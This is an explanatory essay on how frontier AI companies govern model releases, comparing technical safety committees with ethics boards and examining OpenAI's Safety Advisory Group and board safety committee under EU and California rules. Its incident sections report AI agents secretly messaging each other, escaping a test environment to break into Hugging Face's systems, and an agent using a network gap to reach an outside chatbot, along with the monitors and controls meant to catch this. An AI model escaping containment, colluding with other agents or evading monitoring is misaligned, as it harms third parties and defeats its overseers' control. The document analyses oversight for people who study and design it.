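# Technical Safety Committees and Ethics Boards in Frontier AI Research

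## Technical committees and ethics boards: what each is for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the research that produces them. Companies doing this research must repeatedly decide whether to train a model further, let their own staff use it, or release it to the public. Some share the decision with a standing body. A technical safety committee judges test results, safeguards and incidents, and decides whether a model may move to its next stage. An ethics board, which usually has members from outside the company, judges whether a project's aims, uses and effects on society are acceptable. Other fields had similar bodies earlier. Hospitals and universities, for instance, have institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve research on human subjects before it starts.

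A body's name is a poor guide to what it does. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (April 2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier define an ethics board as any "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Their examples include Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leadership on AI. They suggest that such a board could try to bypass a model's safety filter or commission a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), which most people would call technical work. It is safer to sort these bodies by the question each one answers.

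### One release, two questions

Suppose a company has trained a model that finds flaws in widely used software much faster than human experts do. The people who maintain the software could use the model to find and fix them, but attackers could also use it to break in.

A technical committee would want to know how many serious flaws the model finds in a day, how often a determined user gets past its refusals, how many attackers lack this skill today, and how long maintainers take to ship a repair. From the answers it could put together a risk estimate, a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. An open release, it might conclude, would lead to about six serious break-ins in the first half-year that would not otherwise have happened, and a three-month head start for two hundred vetted security teams would bring that down to two. (The numbers are invented, and real estimates are often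 vaguer.)

The estimate doesn't settle whether to go ahead. The large software firms and their customers get most of the benefit, while the break-ins happen to whoever patches slowly, such as a small hospital with one overworked technician. Someone has to decide whether two break-ins are acceptable in exchange for safer software everywhere else, and whether the hospital should have a say or the company should pay for its repairs. These questions call for an acceptability judgement, which is a decision about whether a risk is worth taking, given who gains and who bears it. An ethics board without the estimate would have little evidence to work with. A technical committee that approved the release because two break-ins seemed few would also be making an ethical judgement, probably without noticing.

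### Where the distinction comes from

The usual source for the distinction between risk assessment and risk management is a 1983 report of the US National Research Council, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which followed years of disputes over how federal agencies regulated suspected carcinogens. In the report, risk assessment means identifying a hazard, working out how harm rises with dose, measuring how many people are exposed to what dose, and combining the results into a description of the risk. Risk management means deciding what to do about the risk, taking cost, politics and law into account. The Council's committee wanted agencies to keep the two clearly separate in their reasoning, so that nobody could quietly change an estimate to fit a decision already made.

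The committee advised against moving assessment out of the regulatory agencies into separate organisations, and it wanted assessors and managers to keep talking to each other. It also admitted that assessors fill gaps in the data with choices that science alone cannot settle, such as how to extrapolate from rats on high doses to people on low ones.

*Understanding Risk* (1996), by a later committee of the same Council, took that admission much further. It argued that values enter the estimate from the start, because somebody has to choose which harms to count, for whom, and in what unit. American coal mining between 1950 and 1970 is a standard illustration. Accidental deaths per ton of coal fell while accidental deaths per miner rose, so whether the industry was getting safer depends on the denominator, and no further measurement can settle which one to use. The committee recommended involving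 affected people before the analysis begins, to help frame the question, and again afterward, to help interpret the results.

The 1996 argument is hard to reject, and AI law already provides an example of it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's frontier AI statute, counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage to property. A model that helped swindlers take small sums from a million pensioners, one at a time, would probably fall outside that definition. A technical committee could apply the definition carefully and its estimate would still leave out the pensioners' losses. An ethics board that sees only the finished estimate is therefore consulted too late to do part of its job, and it needs to help decide which harms the committee counts.

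### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Anyone setting up a technical committee faces the same choices.

They list six possible responsibilities for a board: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing the company's overall risk management, interpreting its ethics principles, and serving as a contact point for whistleblowers. Some of these involve the board more closely in live decisions than others. Members can take their time interpreting a principle such as "be socially beneficial", but they must oversee a release on the company's timetable.

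The main choice of legal structure is between a separate entity under contract and a group of the company's own employees. Outsiders find it easier to disagree, and one outside board could serve several companies. Insiders know whom to ask and learn things that are never written down, but management can dissolve an internal group at any time. Meta's Oversight Board is an elaborate version of the separate entity. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, the trust funds a second company, and that company contracts the board's members.

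Membership covers who picks the first members, how members leave, what they know and how much time they give. Existing boards have had between 5 and 22 members. Contested first appointments can end a board, as when Google closed an outside panel about a week after announcing it, amid protests over two of its appointees. A member who gives an hour or two a week can comment on a policy but can hardly check a risk assessment.

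Boards also differ in how binding their decisions are. Some can only advise, while others have an approval right, which lets them stop or delay a step until they agree. Even a company's contractual promise to obey its board can be weak, because the usual remedy for a breach is compensation, which doesn't force the company to comply. Rights attached to a special class of shares or written into the company's charter are more secure, but few companies will want to give up that control. A board without such rights can publish its views, or its members can resign, as nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, did in 2022.

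Resources may be the most important of the five choices. A board needs money, information and access to outside experts, and in many designs all three come from the company it reviews.

### What independence consists of

A board's independence has at least five parts, and it can have some without the others, though people often speak of independence as a single property.

Critics look first at who appoints the members, because a chief executive will tend to pick people they find reasonable. Removal matters just as much, because members whom the company can dismiss over an unwelcome decision must consider whether each vote could lose them their seats. Money affects a board more slowly. An unpaid board will struggle to find members who can give it enough time, while a board that depends on the company for next year's budget has a reason to be agreeable this year, so it is sensible for Meta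 to fund its board in advance. Outsiders learn of a disagreement only if it is published.

Access to information is the easiest part to overlook. A reviewer may be appointed by outsiders, paid by a foundation and free to publish anything, but will still miss whatever management leaves out if management's slides are all they read. Companies can deliberately withhold or delay documents, or bury the important page in a long file. Schuett and colleagues note that directors have the same problem, since many work part-time and rely on what management gives them.

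### Why independence matters: the arithmetic

The cost of lost independence is easy to put in numbers. Take two reviewers who examine the same question, and suppose each misses a given fault with probability p. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both miss it with probability p². If their misses have correlation r, the probability is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

where the second term is the covariance of two yes-or-no events that each happen with probability p.

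If each reviewer misses a fault with probability p = 0.3, one reviewer working alone misses 30 faults in a hundred. Two reviewers whose misses are uncorrelated (r = 0) together miss 9. At r = 0.5 they miss 19.5, so the second reviewer catches half as many additional faults. At r = 1 they miss 30, so the second reviewer adds expense but catches nothing new. In general, a second reviewer cuts the miss rate by (1 − r)·p(1 − p), so the benefit shrinks as the correlation rises.

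If the first reviewer misses a fault, an uncorrelated second reviewer still has a 70% chance of catching it. At r = 0.5, the chance drops to 35%.

No published work appears to have measured r for AI safety reviews, and the formula is best read as a guide to what raises r. Reviewers tend to miss the same things if they read the same summary, rely on the same tests, trained in the same small field or answer to the same executive. Having different employers does not help much if both reviewers work from the same document.

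The formula also treats p as fixed, which can overstate the benefit of a second reviewer. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on a board to do it. If each of two reviewers is less careful because the other is there, and p rises from 0.3 to 0.45, then at r = 0.5 the pair misses about 33% of faults, compared with 30% for one careful reviewer alone.

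So far, both bodies have answered the same question, but a technical committee and an ethics board mostly answer different ones. If a company's plans contain 100 technical faults and 100 oversights about effects on society, two technical committees with r = 0.5 will miss about 20 of the technical faults and all of the social oversights, since neither is looking for them. One technical committee and one ethics board, each missing 30% in its own field, will miss 30 of each. The mixed pair catches many more problems overall, but it misses about 50% more technical faults because no second body is checking for them.

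Those misses also affect the ethics board's decisions. A board that weighs two break-ins against the benefits of a release may reason well and still reach the wrong answer if the true number was twenty. An ethics board therefore doesn't provide a second opinion on a company's safety tests, and a company that wants one has to commission it separately.

### What the law requires

The European Union regulates frontier models under its AI Act and offers companies a Code of Practice as one way to comply. Signing is optional, and companies may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

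The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute copy), which sets out the duties on oversight, keeps the 1983 distinction almost intact. Signatories first estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, as a score, a grid or a probability distribution. In a separate step, they decide whether the risk is acceptable, using their own criteria, mainly tiers of model capability, with a safety margin for anything the tests may have missed. They may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. The same company takes both steps. It must tell the EU's AI Office whether outside input informed its decision, but it does not have to give outsiders a vote.

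Signatories also commit to settling who answers for what inside the company. The Code divides responsibility into four and describes an arrangement that, if a company follows it as far as its risks warrant, counts as enough:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board of directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
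| Ownership: managing the risk and responding to incidents | Executives who run the research or products that give rise to the risk |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance that all this is adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function and outside help as appropriate |

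The table does not include an ethics board. The closest entry is the "suitable independent body (such as a council or board)". An ethics board could fill that role, but so could a council of engineers, because the Code does not require any member to know about ethics or speak for affected people. This is odd, given that signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, with examples that include discrimination, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The four risks that every signatory must assess are narrower: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. A technical committee is well suited to assessing at least three of them.

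The Code is stricter about outside evaluators. Its glossary defines "independent external" people and organisations as those that do not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and that reach their conclusions free from its control. Once a model is on the market, signatories generally have to give these evaluators access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms cover pay, information and publication better than those of most company boards, but they apply to people who test models, not to those who judge whether a release is worth its risks.

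California's SB 53 prescribes less structure but has stricter rules on honesty. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, how they use third parties, and how they set up "internal governance practices" to make sure this happens. The statute lets each company choose those practices. A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes materially false statements about it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

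The statute requires a large developer to give staff who work on safety risks a way to report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. This gives directors a source of information that management has not filtered. AGORA's text of the statute does not require an ethics board, though it lists ethicists as possible members of a 14-person consortium planning a public computing cluster.

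As a side effect of the penalty clause, a company that writes an ethics board into its published framework, with a defined role in release decisions, makes a promise that the Attorney General can enforce. Lawyers will presumably advise companies to avoid this by leaving the board out of the framework.

When free to choose, companies have mostly left their own executives to judge both how large a risk is and whether it is acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates decide on the basis of one recommendation, which must include arguments that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision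 to its chief scientist. The four members of the Frontier AI Governance Board at G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, are all company officers, including the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Naver, in South Korea, leaves the final decision to its board of directors or the board's risk committee.

New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that, like California's, centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two new California laws on auditors. One creates a voluntary tier of state-credentialed auditors, and the other will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification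 and on auditors who work inside the companies.

### Internal audit

The fourth row of the Code's table depends on internal audit, which banks and listed companies have had for decades and frontier AI companies are only starting to consider. Internal auditors check whether governance, risk management and controls work in practice. They report directly to the board of directors, so that the managers they examine cannot edit the findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which such auditors could work.

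At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model behaves. These checks give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive, slow releases, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. At the system level, auditors would check access controls, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they would examine the committees themselves, including whether the right people made a release decision with the right information, and whether anyone overrode them. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, but they can confirm that policies exist without showing that anyone follows them. Equifax, the American credit bureau, had risk registers and incident policies on file in 2017 when attackers got in through a known flaw that the company had not patched.

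Choosing between internal and external auditors involves a trade-off between access and apparent independence. Employees have the most access and pose the least risk of leaks, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their own company, and an engineer who moves into audit may have to check controls they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent but knows less about the company, which may hesitate to show it anything sensitive. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists as needed.

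Timing audits is harder because most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, while major AI models have been coming out roughly every 110 days, so about three releases would pass between audits. The paper proposes keeping annual audits for governance, checking whatever changes fastest more often, and adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

An auditor of this kind could establish that a technical committee met before a release, saw the full test results and was not overruled, or that an ethics board received its papers the night before the vote. It is not the auditor's job to judge whether the hospital should have borne the risk.

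## OpenAI: an internal safety group under a nonprofit board committee

OpenAI reviews its most capable models in three layers. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders, studies the test results and recommends what to do. Management accepts or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of directors, oversees the decision and can stop a release. The SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The company, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation, meaning a business with a public mission in its charter, and has its own board.

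The Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee are both technical safety committees. OpenAI also has advisory councils, including one on users' well-being, but its written release procedure gives them no role.

### One release through the framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure, which covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harms: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, which requires safeguards during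 development too.

Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, is a good example of these steps because it was the first model to reach the upper threshold.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. It treats the scores as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", slower work such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders. In August OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and it then gathered more evidence. On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without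 a person guiding each step.

The next step is a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could happen, the safeguards against each route, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. It covers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which cause the harm on their own initiative. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing severe risks.

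"OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or the chief executive's designee, then makes the go/no-go decision and is responsible for "accepting any residual risks". The SAG therefore estimates the risk, and one executive judges whether it is acceptable. The chief executive can also decide without hearing from the SAG, because under the framework the group has no power to "filibuster".

The SSC can look into the process, review a decision and demand reports from management. If necessary, the board can reverse the decision.

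| Body | Members | How it decides | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | Company leaders, whom management appoints for one-year terms; the framework gives no names | The chair, also management's choice, makes any final decision; the framework sets no quorum or voting rule | Recommends |
| Management | The chief executive or a delegate | One person decides | Approves or rejects, with or without a recommendation |
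| SSC | Part-time directors of the Foundation, with Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair | The framework sets no quorum or voting rule | Reviews; since October 2025 it can also require safeguards or halt a release |

When OpenAI reorganised the SSC in September 2024, its members were Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026.

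Astra also exposed a gap in the framework, which requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. It had not done so by the time Astra arrived. On 18 August OpenAI said that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework, and that it was holding back some of its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical four days later and released it within days.

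Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates at two American groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the Astra safeguards as improvised when they were needed. That seems fair, although the rule had some effect, since OpenAI stopped valuable training when it was supposed to under its framework. The weakness is when OpenAI wrote the standard. A company that defines "safe enough" while a finished product waits has an obvious reason to choose a definition the product can meet, and the SAG, which advises on the definition, consists of the company's leaders.

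### What the attorneys general added

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025, it restructured that business into the present corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the restructuring but allowed it in exchange for 20 concessions, several of which concern the SSC. Not For Private Gain reviewed each concession.

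When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve what the company does on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. The SSC's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. Within a year, at least one other director also had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties to each.

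This is a considerable change on paper. Under the April 2025 framework, the board's remedy was to reverse a decision management had already made, when a product may already have customers and a launch date. An approval right lets the SSC withhold consent beforehand. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a news report, describes the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. That is compatible with the framework if management decides first and the SSC can then block the decision.

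A contract alone would be weak protection for this right, but the Foundation also holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. It could in principle replace a board that ignored the committee, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board, so they would be voting to remove themselves.

The scope of the right is also unclear. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not published the contract by September 2026 and had not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. The group asked, for example, whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Under the published terms, the SSC's review could cover only what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, or it could also cover who is buying the model and for what purpose, which would bring it closer to the work of an ethics board.

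### A second framework, with a smaller role for the SAG

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show regulators how it meets its legal duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its threshold for severe harm is close to SB 53's, which is much lower than the older framework's. It also covers harmful manipulation, a category the older framework leaves out. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, but also to some internal uses where a model might evade oversight.

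The SAG appears in the document three times. OpenAI's recorded justification for considering a model's risks acceptable is informed by recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". OpenAI may ask independent experts for opinions to help the SAG assess a proposed release. The SAG is also one of seven parties, including the general counsel and the chief compliance officer, that may propose changes to the document, but OpenAI's legal department runs the process. Material changes go "for oversight" to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes.

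In the 2025 framework, by contrast, the SAG approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm), decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version and argues that its weaker wording casts doubt on OpenAI's commitment to whatever it omits. OpenAI (2026) replies, in effect, that the document omits nothing, because the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes further than the law requires.

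OpenAI's reply is reasonable about its own practice but doesn't address enforcement. California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. OpenAI's SB 53 framework gives the SAG a modest role, while the fuller role is set out in an older document that OpenAI treats as voluntary. The SB 53 framework does refer readers to the older document's appendix on decision-making for "additional detail". Lawyers would have to judge whether that reference makes the appendix enforceable, and OpenAI's lawyers presumably worded it carefully.

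### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the case Elon Musk brought over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. Kolter described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that models were delayed many other times while the committee waited for information or data it had requested before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

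This sworn testimony rules out the most cynical view of the SSC, that it approves whatever it receives. But Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, notes that details of when and why the committee acted are missing. Kolter's description would fit a three-day delay to finish a test or a three-month delay over a serious danger. "Requested" is also a mild word for a body that can order a halt. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the SSC, or that the SSC has not yet asked for much.

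The critics also list a claim that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. That claim can't be resolved from the SSC's record. If the SSC reviewed the release, its reasoning would be worth reading.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of this, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

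People inside OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for two months. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the timeline from OpenAI's technical report, a conference talk by its researchers and press coverage. On 12 May, AI agents that should have been working separately began exchanging messages. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages that month but didn't understand their significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July.

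The agents then found another way out. Around 700 of them took part in a weekend-long attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent had not been running on these evaluations.

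Researchers and incident responders therefore knew some of what had happened early on, and at least twice OpenAI carried on. The responders gave the advice on 27 June. It is less clear who approved the restart on 7 July, which the critics' account attributes only to the company. It could have been the team running the evaluation, a senior manager or the SAG. The critics could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes, or whether the SSC had any part in these decisions. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation. Сизов reported that, as of mid-September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents.

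The agents got out of the laboratory rather than a released product, so the written procedure may never have brought the matter to the SAG or the SSC. The incident therefore does not necessarily show that the committees failed. The 2025 framework is built around deployment. A model reaches the SAG when OpenAI plans to release it, or to use it internally as an agent that substantially extends what AI can do. OpenAI could choose to review a model during development if its forecasts suggested a severe risk, but otherwise a research model in a test environment could advance far without a Capabilities Report.

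The reviewers also depended on others to recognise a problem, because a committee can't use an approval right to stop something it hasn't heard about. The people with the relevant facts in May and June did not think they were important, so even an honest briefing might have left them out. A committee could guard against this by asking for all containment failures, however small, rather than only those that management considers serious. OpenAI could usefully disclose whether the SSC had such a rule.

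To its credit, OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot", brought in the security company CrowdStrike and published a long technical report on 26 August. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems in 2026, but the critics consider OpenAI's case the most serious.

### Pauses and stage reviews

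OpenAI changed considerably between August and November, though it disputes the first change to become public. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities, divided by subject.

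The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "disband", but the arrangement matters to the SAG because it depends on others to prepare its reports. Specialists who work inside research teams may know the models better, but they may be slower to notice a danger that falls between two specialties. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, began as a cybersecurity test and became a case of models evading control.

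On 18 August, OpenAI announced its first training pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest model it meant to release, and it was holding back its largest planned training run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the company was extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

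The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. An agent working on a training task had used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI still responded much faster than in the summer, when the agents' messages continued for about eight weeks before it opened a security response.

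During this pause, OpenAI set out a stricter principle for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because new abilities keep appearing in new models.

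OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the most complete description of the new system. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

During research, when OpenAI can't yet rely on a model to behave well, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models try to break out. When staff start using a model for real work, the model gains access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Once staff are using the model, OpenAI monitors everything it does.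 Public release exposes the model to users who want to cause harm, so OpenAI adds outside tests for its most capable models and investigates suspicious accounts after release.

OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. In September, however, most of the delay seems to have come before the order, while people worked out what was happening.

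These stage reviews correct the main weakness that the summer exposed, since a model now undergoes a formal check well before release. They do less to settle who performs the check. The SSC oversees the decisions at each stage, but review by the SAG is optional. If the team that wants to advance a model also decides whether to involve the SAG, the SAG could miss the difficult cases.

The SAG did gain one definite power, which is to decide whether OpenAI publishes an incident when people disagree. Any employee may propose publication. Before that, the SAG had the final say mainly on technical questions, such as whether a borderline model falls under the framework. The new power helps staff who want something disclosed, but it means that a group of company leaders, all appointed by management, decides whether the public should learn of the company's mistakes.

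### How independent the SSC is

The SAG isn't independent, and OpenAI doesn't claim it is. Management appoints its members each year and can decline to reappoint them. Independence matters for the SSC, which exists to stop management when necessary.

By September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, Kolter was the only director of the Foundation who did not also sit on the company's board. Every other member of the SSC therefore also had responsibilities to the company. Directors have the same legal duty on safety decisions in both roles, because the attorneys general insisted on it. But a director who has approved a product schedule for the company may find it hard to question that schedule on the SSC. In July, OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who serve on both boards and run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

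The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September and pays for its charitable work on disease, jobs and other causes. A delayed release could reduce the value of that stake. The rule against considering stockholders' financial interests therefore applies to the SSC's own parent organisation, one of the largest stockholders.

The critics' more practical worry is that the SSC's members, all part-time directors, may have too little time for the work. The critics found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff to support its oversight of the company. It had made several hires for its grantmaking and still had no chief executive. The Foundation could have oversight staff that OpenAI hasn't announced, but testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, suggests it doesn't. He said in the Musk trial that the company is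 the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

A few full-time expert staff would make a large difference to such a committee, because they could check things that a director working one day a month can only ask about, such as whether the company tested its monitors or had them switched on.

Christiano's arrival partly addresses this. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has worked on testing frontier models for the US government. OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC, with only a non-voting observer's seat at the company. The attorneys general required a second director with this kind of seat by late October 2026, and he appears to be that director. The Foundation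 linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general in general terms, but did not say he was the required director.

Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, but he will recuse himself there from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The announcement places no such limit on his work for the SSC. The recusal prevents him from judging OpenAI for the government while he serves on the company's board, but it also means the government loses one of its more experienced evaluators.

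In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, released the day he joined, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, stressing that these figures are rough personal beliefs. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining did not endorse OpenAI's practices. He wants outsiders to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

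He is hardly a compliant appointee, but he comes from the same small field as the people whose work he will review and once ran the equivalent team, so he may share some of their blind spots. His appointment makes the SSC better at finding technical faults but does not add someone who speaks for, say, the customers of a hospital's software supplier.

OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which may be an even larger test for the SSC. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale.

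### The letter from three dismissed employees

If the SSC has no staff of its own, much of what it knows must come from OpenAI's employees, either through management or directly. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired a week earlier, warned the SSC in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that this source of information was at risk. They also addressed the warning to the SAG and a body called the Mission Advisory Council.

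All three had worked on evidence that such committees need. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. Mikita Balesni had studied how models behave in alignment tests and had also taken part in the investigation.

Much of the letter answers accusations circulating about the three. They deny leaking information to a news outlet about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni say they dealt with outside organisations as part of their jobs, under policies that OpenAI was still writing, and Balesni adds that senior people supported the work and board members knew about it. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked IT to remove that access, opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also object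 to a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, so it can't establish whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI may have had grounds that the letter doesn't address, and companies with valuable secrets have to control who shares what with outsiders. The letter makes a stronger case about the effects of the dismissals. If staff can't tell which conversations with outside experts could get them fired, they will have fewer of those conversations, whatever OpenAI intended. They could easily become as cautious about talking to directors.

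OpenAI's 2025 framework offers some protection by letting any employee report a suspected breach and ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation. These rules help employees who already have a concern. The researchers who noticed the agents' messages in May had only a puzzling observation, which people usually discuss with colleagues, some of whom may work elsewhere.

The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside safety assessors into the company, support open discussion between its researchers and other safety organisations, and stop making models harder to monitor. The following month, OpenAI named four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

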